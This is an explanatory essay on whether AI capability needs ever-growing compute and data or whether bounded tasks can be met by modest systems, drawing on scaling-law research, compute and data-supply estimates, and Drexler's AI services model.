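# Does capability growth require ever-larger resources, or can sufficient AI systems be built for bounded tasks?

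## What "capability", "resources" and "enough for the task" mean

A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat every human player. Handheld devices were already close to that in August 2009, when Pocket Fritz 4 scored 9.5 out of 10 in a Buenos Aires tournament that included grandmasters, as ChessBase reported in *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009). It ran on a phone with a 528 MHz processor, according to *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page by HIARCS, which made the program's chess engine. The newest general-purpose AI models need far more computing hardware. Anthropic and SpaceXAI both use Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In its profile *Colossus 2*, the research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and company filings to estimate that the site had cost about $35.8 billion by August 2026 and may reach $58.0 billion early in 2027. A more recent Epoch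 AI ranking puts the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the most of any known AI data centre.

Each advance in the most capable AI systems has tended to require more computation and data than the last. Some people infer that useful AI must keep growing too. Others argue that a system for a defined task needs only enough capability for that task, much as a good dentist need not keep getting smarter. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since people use "capability", "resources" and "enough" to mean several different things.

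Capability means what a system can do, measured by its success on tasks or by a composite of many tests. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that a capability holds only under specific conditions, so the same model may do well in English and worse in a language with little text online. They call an AI system narrow if it performs one task or a few very similar ones, as a chess program does, and general-purpose if it performs a variety of tasks. The frontier is the set of the most capable systems at a given date. Resources are the computation and data that go into a system, and the money, chips and electricity needed to provide them.

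### How developers make a language model

Most of the dispute concerns language models. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. According to OpenAI's user guide, an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so 2 trillion tokens are roughly 1.5 trillion words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has.

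Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average, over every token in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gives it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Some publications report the same quantity as log-perplexity.

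Lower loss usually goes with more capability, but the two are different. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish direct measures such as loss, which improve continuously, from abilities such as solving coding problems, which may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. A forecast of loss therefore only indirectly predicts what a model will be useful for.

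Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most data. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months for a leading model, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on examples of a particular task, for instance a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and training rewards the good ones, based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

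Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, and the two sides disagree about whether to count it.

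### Two estimates of compute

Researchers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers. Training compute is the total used to train a model, and inference compute is what the trained model uses each time it runs. Two short formulas give both to a fair approximation, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

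The 2 is one multiplication and one addition, because for every token the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. Training needs this forward pass to get a prediction, then a backward pass to work out how the loss would change if the parameters were slightly different. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing computer code, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation because it does the calculation once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the inputs of each layer. That adds 4 operations to the 2, giving 6 per parameter per token.

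*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used these factors to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting such laws, still uses the factor of 6. The short formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to the others in the text. This computation is minor for a large model processing a short passage, but it grows with the length of the passage, so the formulas underestimate the compute needed for very long documents. Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and for these models N should count only the parameters in use.

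Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Running it takes 2 × (7 × 10^9) = 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP, or 14 billion operations, per token.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a real model of this size, the smallest in a family that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens each. It has 7 billion parameters, and training it took 184,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Dividing the formula's estimate of 8.4 × 10^22 operations by the number of seconds in those hours gives about 127 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is around 40% of the A100's rated maximum, a plausible rate for a large training run. By the same formula, the 70-billion-parameter version should have needed ten times the compute, and it took 9.3 times the chip-hours.

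Since 6 × N × D is three times 2 × N × D, running a model has used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that is 6 trillion tokens. A company that used it to sort a million customer messages a day, at 200 tokens each, would need 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP a day, about six hours of work for one A100 at the rate above. At that pace, the company would take about 82 years to match the compute used in training. A service with hundreds of millions of users could match it in weeks.

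### Bounded tasks and their bars

A bounded task has a stated kind of input, a stated result, and a limit on time and resources. This definition follows the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of an AI service, which LessWrong's entry on the term describes as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. The bar is the level of performance a given task requires. A system is sufficient if it meets the bar, whether or not a better system exists.

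Sorting support messages is a bounded task with a clear standard for success. The input is one message, the output is one department out of perhaps a dozen, and the limit might be a second and a fraction of a cent per message. If the staff who now do the job send 95% of messages to the right department, a system that does the same is sufficient. With a better system, slightly fewer messages would need forwarding, and the company might reasonably not pay for that.

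The bar depends on the use, though, and people can change it. If one message in ten thousand reports a gas leak, a 95% bar may be far too low for that message, and the company will want a higher bar or a separate check. Chess has an obvious bar if the aim is to beat people, but when programs compete with each other, the bar rises whenever a rival improves.

Finding new mathematics has no such bar. Nobody can state in advance which result would be enough, mathematicians would never say they had all the theorems they wanted, and a stronger system may find theorems that a weaker one misses. A piece of the work can still be bounded. "Prove this particular statement within a week, in a form that a computer can check" has a definite input, result, limit and test of success, but it may require more capability than any existing system has. A bounded task can be beyond a small system, so showing that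 a task is bounded does not establish what resources it requires.

### Four different costs

"AI keeps getting more expensive" and "AI keeps getting cheaper" can both be true because they can refer to different costs. There are at least four: the cost of advancing the frontier, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, the cost of running a trained system, and society's total spending on all three.

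The cost of advancing the frontier has risen steeply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the hardware cost of the first Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, at $7 billion. That is a fifth of the August 2026 figure for Colossus 2, though the two estimates may not cover the same items. A data centre's cost also overstates the cost of developing a single model, because one site can host many training runs and serve customers between them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars.

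Once an AI system has reached a given level of capability, reaching that level again gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that labels photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips did more computation per dollar and better methods needed less computation for the same accuracy. Software progress is the fall in required compute that comes from better algorithms and data. For AI models in general, a guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that software progress cuts the training compute for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Because the range is so wide, the claim that required compute is falling is much better supported than the tenfold figure.

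Running costs can rise or fall. A smaller model costs less per token, and better chips make every operation cheaper. But users care about the cost per finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model processes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, often without showing them to the user. If the 7-billion-parameter model reads a 200-token message and then writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning about it, it uses 26 times as much compute as it would to read the message alone, while the compute per token stays the same.

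Total spending is price times quantity, and the quantity has been growing fast. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year. These sums include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and omit every other company, so they only roughly measure what society spends on AI. They are consistent with what the firms say about demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

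A single improvement can push these costs in opposite directions. Pilz and colleagues model developers as converting money into compute, and compute into performance. When either conversion improves, a given level of performance needs less money, so smaller developers can reach it (the "access effect"). The same money also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can move ahead (the "performance effect").

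Suppose that reaching the frontier costs $100 million this year, that one developer pays it, and that efficiency then improves tenfold. Next year, reaching the same level costs $10 million, and fifty organisations each pay to do so. Meanwhile, the leading developer raises its own budget to $300 million to go further. The cost of the fixed level has fallen by 90%, the cost of the frontier has tripled, and total spending on training has risen from $100 million to $800 million. All three changes can happen together, so someone who quotes only one of them can make AI look either cheap or expensive.

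### Three positions

One view is that increasing capability requires ever more resources, because each step takes more computation and data than the last. On this view, efficiency gains do not stop resource use from growing, because developers use them to pursue greater capability.

Another view is that a system for a bounded task doesn't need to grow once it can do that task well enough. Much of what people want from AI consists of such tasks, or can be divided into them, so AI can be useful without ever-larger frontier systems.

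The last view is that developers can get narrow skill with the fewest resources by fine-tuning a large general model for the task or distilling it into a smaller one. On this view, small systems can be sufficient, but only if someone has first built a large one.

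## The case that more capability takes ever more resources

Researchers have repeatedly found that when developers train the same kind of language model with more parameters, text and compute, its loss falls along a smooth curve that keeps getting flatter. Each further step down takes many times the resources of the one before. If capability comes from lower loss, anyone who wants more of it has to keep multiplying those resources. The history of AI research also supports this view. General methods that use more computation have usually beaten cleverer specialised ones, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the "bitter lesson".

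### The scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each resource, provided the others weren't in short supply. In a power law, multiplying the resource by a fixed number always multiplies the loss by a fixed number. Twice the parameters gave 0.95 times the loss. For training compute C, split well between size and data, they found

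Loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

so ten times the compute gave 0.89 times the loss. The shape of the network hardly mattered: they could vary its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and change the loss only slightly. This made scale look like the dependable way to improve a model, and it let developers forecast the loss of a large model before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues did add that the curve must flatten out at some point, since it can't go all the way to zero.

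The formula that most later work uses comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which covers how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier experiments' use of one training schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

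They tested the new advice on a large model. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With about the same compute they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, and it was cheaper to run. Their formula for the loss is

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

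for N parameters and D training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The last two terms together are the reducible loss, the only part that more resources can remove.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found a mistake in the fitted values (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. The original values matched the data poorly and implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected values imply about 20, in line with the 20 used for Chinchilla itself. One of the original Chinchilla authors confirmed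 that the error occurred because the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit (2022), unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected fit (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

### What the next improvement costs

Halving A/N^α requires multiplying N by 2^(1/α), and halving B/D^β requires multiplying D by 2^(1/β). When compute is split optimally between N and D, the two terms keep a constant ratio, so halving the reducible loss with the least compute means halving both terms. Compute is proportional to N × D, so it has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α) × 2^(1/β).

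| To halve the reducible loss | Size | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | × 7.7 | × 11.4 | × 88 |
| Corrected fit | × 7.3 | × 6.7 | × 49 |

The 88 becomes 91 with the rounded exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, 0.34 and 0.28. The 49 isn't exact either, since moving both corrected exponents up or down by their standard error of 0.02 gives anything from 40 to 61. The estimates are only precise enough to say "about ninety times" and "about fifty times", and the second comes from the better fit.

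Starting from Chinchilla and applying the corrected fit three times gives the following.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| One halving | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.9 × 10^25 | 0.078 | 1.896 |
| Two halvings | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 1.4 × 10^27 | 0.039 | 1.856 |
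| Three halvings | 28 trillion | 410 trillion | 6.8 × 10^28 | 0.020 | 1.837 |

The first 49-fold increase in compute cuts the total loss by 4%, and the third cuts it by only 1%. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which falls between the amounts needed for the first and second halvings. The third halving would need about 140 times as much compute as Grok 4.

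Later work has mostly upheld the advice to grow model size and data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) made several changes to the original analysis and got much the same guidance. The Chinchilla formula is less settled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised version. On one large set of training runs, the revised formula had about a third of the original's error when extrapolating to larger models, but it was hardly better on the furthest extrapolations. The third halving in the table is a very long extrapolation, so its figures are rough.

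In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that with Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. Computer scientists would normally call a problem intractable if the compute it needed grew as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. Ord grants that progress over time has been impressive, but he criticises the progress per unit of resources, noting that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before.

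Ord's millionfold figure is the increase in compute needed to halve the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. The fiftyfold figure is for halving only the rest. By the corrected formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, because the irreducible part, E, is 1.82. Ord also observes that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a power law and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling, but an irreducible loss is enough to produce such a bend. The fiftyfold figure is a fairer measure of what a developer can still gain, and it is large enough to support the argument.

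### The supply of text

More compute alone won't produce these improvements. Enlarging the model without adding training text shrinks the A/N^α term but leaves the B/D^β term unchanged. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the reducible loss.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public human-written text good enough for training amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for repeated use, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The third halving in the table above would need more than the central estimate. With the original exponents, it would need about 2,070 trillion tokens, about twice the top of the range. At the best ratio of text to parameters, the whole stock would support a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which Villalobos and colleagues expected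 developers to reach in 2028. Their 80% range for when a single model would use all the text was 2026 to 2032.

Developers often use text faster than this to lower running costs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. A smaller model trained on much more text can be almost as good and is cheaper to run. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained on 286 tokens per parameter, 14 times the Chinchilla ratio. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they trained frontier models at five times the Chinchilla ratio, and by 2025 at a hundred times.

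There is some reason to doubt these dates. In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It then raised its estimate because carefully filtered web pages were as useful as books and scientific papers, and because models could benefit from training on the same text more than once. The gains from repetition typically diminish after about four passes, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026).

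Developers can also have models write new training text. This risks what researchers call model collapse, in which rare words, facts and styles gradually disappear as each model learns from the output of the last. *Generating Pretraining Tokens* deals with this by training a generator to rewrite human text faithfully and bring out whatever the model being trained can still learn from it. This makes the supply of human text go further, but still depends on it. Villalobos and colleagues found in 2024 that synthetic text had reliably helped only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

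Making up for a shortage of data with synthetic text also takes compute. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one. So if the generator is as large as the model being trained, and the model is trained on each token once, generating the text adds a third to the training compute, not counting any text that the developer discards.

If the text did run out, progress wouldn't stop at once. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers could keep enlarging models on a fixed stock of text and, before gains levelled off, improve them as much as if they had scaled up compute by up to a hundred times, balanced between model size and data. They also expect the shortage to draw enough money into synthetic data and more efficient learning to solve the problem.

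### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put more and more compute into reinforcement learning and into longer reasoning at run time. Both improve results, which again raises the question of how much compute further gains require.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to estimate how much compute reinforcement learning needs. The first chart, for o1, shows scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Using 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant number of points, and reinforcement learning adds about half as many as reasoning does. Going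 from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would therefore take four tenfold increases instead of two, or about 10,000 times the compute.

A later chart fits this pattern, with scores for o1 and its successor o3 rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. Ord's other comparisons are weaker. He finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which fits the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, but the tenfold figure is an assumption.

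The returns are probably poor because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning of this kind, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. In *Writing*, a list of his essays, Ord estimates that this reduces the information gained per hour of training by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

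So far this inefficiency has added little to total training compute, because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and o3 might have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord makes what he calls an educated guess that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, that would use five years of the world's electricity.

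That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into better answers. A developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time the model answers a question. If an answer costs one cent, a hundred times more reasoning raises the cost to a dollar, no matter how many customers there are.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the numbers. Ord read his slopes from a handful of points on charts that revealed little about the underlying compute. A newer training method in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues) also has more than twice the slope of an older standard one, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If the slope also doubled at the frontier, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reasoning at any fixed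 level of capability falls quickly, so the burden on users may be temporary.

This seriously weakens the 10,000 figure but does less damage to the general argument, because with either slope, steady gains still require inputs that keep multiplying. In February 2026, Ord stated his view in a way that doesn't depend on the exact slope. He wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that every kind of compute scaling gives steady gains from exponentially growing inputs, and that such growth can't go on forever.

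In November 2025, Ord expected that reinforcement learning might bring another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before it became too expensive. Progress did not visibly slow in the following months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score, the best model's score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about the same pace as before. This doesn't refute Ord, because the scores don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or larger pretraining runs.

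### How fast training compute has grown, and what could slow it

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At five times a year, compute grows 49-fold about every two years and five months, which is enough to halve the reducible loss even without better methods.

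The growth has been uneven. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. It attributes the pause to chip shortages and the time it takes to build data centres, and treats it as a delay rather than the end of the trend.

Part of the growth came from lengthening training runs, which can't go on for much longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, annual growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster to make up for it.

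The supply of chips is a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total stock of AI compute grew about threefold. OpenAI could outpace the world because it started with a small share. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock. To keep up fourfold growth, investment in AI hardware, already near $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

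It also takes about two years to build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about 2.5 times the 1.5 million for Colossus 2 fourteen months earlier, in November 2026. At the recent pace of doubling every seven months, capacity would rise fourfold over that period, so the capacity of the largest data centre will grow more slowly than it has recently unless another site overtakes Hyperion.

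Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. It needs one or two years to build a $3 billion data centre, and two or three for one costing $10–30 billion, which may need its own power plant. At around $300 billion, it would need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so each delay pushes back everything after it. Epoch AI estimates that these delays would move OpenAI's first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030, on the earlier trend, to about 2035. It is less sure of the size of the effect than of its direction. Data centres can also be built faster, as when xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days.

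These limits would not stop compute from growing. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow for years, and the chips would keep improving. But the limits could slow that growth, and if capability needs exponentially growing compute, capability growth should then slow too, except where better methods make up the difference.

### Loss and usefulness

The main objection to the whole argument is that low loss matters only for what it lets a model do, and a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in capability. Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.05 lower than Gopher's by the original formula, and about 0.03 lower by the corrected one. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

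A small drop in average loss can bring a large gain in capability. Most tokens are easy to predict, and many models can finish "the United States of". The few tokens that decide whether a proof works or a program runs contribute little to the average loss. Errors also compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it does so 61% of the time. That improvement of half a percentage point per step might hardly change the loss, but it is enough for a model that usually failed the task to complete it more often than not.

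Recent progress is consistent with the objection. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it studied. Those three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy, so the speed-up may not extend to other areas.

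Defenders of the position can concede nearly all of this. The objection shows that an improvement may matter much more than the fall in loss suggests, but not that it takes less compute. The next gain still requires a further fall in loss, and by the scaling law that means multiplying compute again. The capability index shows the same pattern, rising by a steady number of points a year while training compute grows fivefold a year. Better methods account for part of that rise, so compute alone would have added fewer points.

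The points on an index are arbitrary units, so ten points near the top could be worth far more to users than ten near the bottom. Ord says that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures, and that if financial returns grow fast enough, companies would be right to keep multiplying their spending. "Diminishing returns" is therefore a fair description of the models' loss, but may be wrong about their value. Even so, the claim that more capability takes ever more resources still stands.

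Scaling laws apply more narrowly than people often assume. Each one describes the resources needed to improve one method, trained on one kind of data, over the range that researchers have tested. The constants change when the method changes, and one source on how much they have changed is OpenAI's record of its own pretraining loss, mentioned in *AI #196* (2026), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Transformer illustrates how much method matters with Grok 4, which xAI pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but which reviewers didn't find markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

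A scaling law also doesn't specify how good a model must be to do a given task. In 2023, Epoch AI tried to set that threshold for work as demanding as writing a scientific paper. It counted a model as good enough if a human judge would need to read a whole paper's worth of its text to tell it from an expert's. The lower the model's reducible loss, the more text the judge needs. To convert this threshold into an amount of compute, the forecasters had to guess how long the text should be and how much slower a human judge is than a perfect one, and they called these guesses "highly speculative".

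The first guess alone, about text length, ranged from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. If the reducible loss must fall in inverse proportion to the length of the text, then under the paper's exponents the high end of that range requires about thirteen orders of magnitude more compute than the low end. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the guess about length, and hardly any from the scaling law.

The company that sorts support messages has a simpler problem, but the law doesn't help there either. The formula has no term for the share of messages that reach the right department, so if the current model's share is too low, the company can't tell from the formula whether it needs fifty times the compute or a few thousand labelled examples.

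## The case that a bounded task needs only a bounded system

Once a company's system sends enough support messages to the right department, a better one is worth little to it. People who think AI can be useful without growing forever, including those who make the comparison with a good dentist, treat this as the normal case. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful work consists largely of bounded tasks.
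2. Each of these tasks has a bar, and performance above the bar is worth little.
3. The resources needed to meet a fixed bar are finite, and they fall over time.
4. Therefore, useful AI need not grow without limit.

Premise 3 has the strongest support, including the steep fall in the cost of training a program to label ImageNet photographs. But a finite cost could still be a trillion dollars. The argument is reassuring only if fairly modest systems can perform well enough on most of the tasks people care about.

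Critics can attack any of the premises. If valuable work doesn't divide into bounded tasks, premise 1 fails. If competitors keep raising the standard a system must meet, premise 2 fails. And if a small system is cheap only because someone has already paid for a large one, premise 3 leaves out much of the cost.

### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019) gave the fullest early version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*. At the time, writers on advanced AI usually imagined a single agent that would improve itself until it surpassed humans at everything. Drexler started instead from systems that developers were already building, such as those that translated text or recognised faces. He described them as services, each producing a limited result with limited resources in a limited time.

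On this model, AI becomes general by adding more services, including the service of developing new ones. Drexler compared this to a company. A chemical manufacturer needs specialists in organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations. They can train at the same time because each needs to know little of what the others know, and the company would gain almost nothing by merging their daily work into one job.

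He also sketched how software could match each request to the right service. It would represent each task and each service as a long list of numbers, with similar tasks getting similar lists, and send each request to the service with the closest match. If no service was close enough, a development service would train a new system to fill the gap. The matching was already practical in 2019, when Alibaba used a similar method to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

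Drexler thought most definitions of superintelligence confused learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, but an expert for being able to solve hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve those problems. Developers routinely separate learning from competence by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that learns nothing more. A general ability to learn can therefore belong to the development process, and no single product has to be competent at everything.

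Drexler's limits apply to a service and not to its development, which he wrote could use far more computation, information and time than a typical service needs. A service can also be large. His favourite example was translation, which is clearly bounded because the job ends once the text is translated. But a system that translates chemistry books does better if it knows chemistry, and Drexler thought the best translation system would know practically everything about the world.

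He estimated how much computation three services needed to work at about a human pace, so that he could compare computers with the brain. The estimates use systems from 2014 to 2016 that came close to human quality on narrow tasks. He didn't set out to show that services would need little computation, since his main concern was whether people could control advanced AI.

| Task | Pace | Operations per second |
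|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in images | 10 images a second | 10 billion |
| Transcribing speech | One speaker in real time | 1 billion |
| Translating text | One sentence a second | 100 billion |

A machine that cost $150,000 in 2017 could do about 10^15 operations per second, enough in principle to run 10,000 of these translators at once. These tasks required few resources at the quality people then expected.

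### Objections to the services model

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he was broadly sympathetic to the prediction that services would replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. But he doubted that services would remain competitive, mainly because he disputed premise 1. He argued that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. To write his response, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepted that an advanced system might have distinct parts, but he expected the best ones to be found through training, and people might not be able to specify or even understand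 them.

A task can be bounded without being divisible. "Write a 2,000-word response to this report by Friday" has a stated input, result and limit, even if one system has to do all of it. Ngo's example is therefore consistent with premise 1, but it makes the conclusion less comforting. The more of a job a single system has to handle as a whole, the more capable it must be, and some bounded tasks may need a system close to the frontier.

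Ngo also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, building them once, in a single system, could take fewer resources than meeting each bar separately, which challenges premise 3. Drexler replied to the general idea in emails that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah quoted in the comments on Shah's 2019 summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler wrote that unified agents seem more efficient only because people picture them as a closed box and forget how much machinery the box must contain.

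That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A hundred services that each learn English from scratch need a hundred copies of machinery that the closed box needs only once. A better answer, in Drexler's report, is that services can call on other services, so all hundred could share one that understands language. But that shared service might have to be very large. Ngo was not persuaded in any case. In a later comment, reproduced in *open thread 208* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he repeated that he expected unified systems without separate modules.

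Shah's own objection came from the recent history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, engineers used to divide a problem into stages and build a component for each. They then got better results from end-to-end training, in which one model learns to go from input to final result. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computation, and integrated systems to replace them gradually as compute, data and model capacity grew. This challenges premise 2, because a company's system may stop being good enough if its rivals switch to a better one.

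Drexler regarded end-to-end training as compatible with his model. A system trained end to end to turn English sentences into French ones still only translates. After their exchange, Shah also thought it reasonable to expect that even tightly integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks. His prediction is about which system performs best, but where the required level of performance is fixed, a buyer may still sensibly choose the system that needs less computation.

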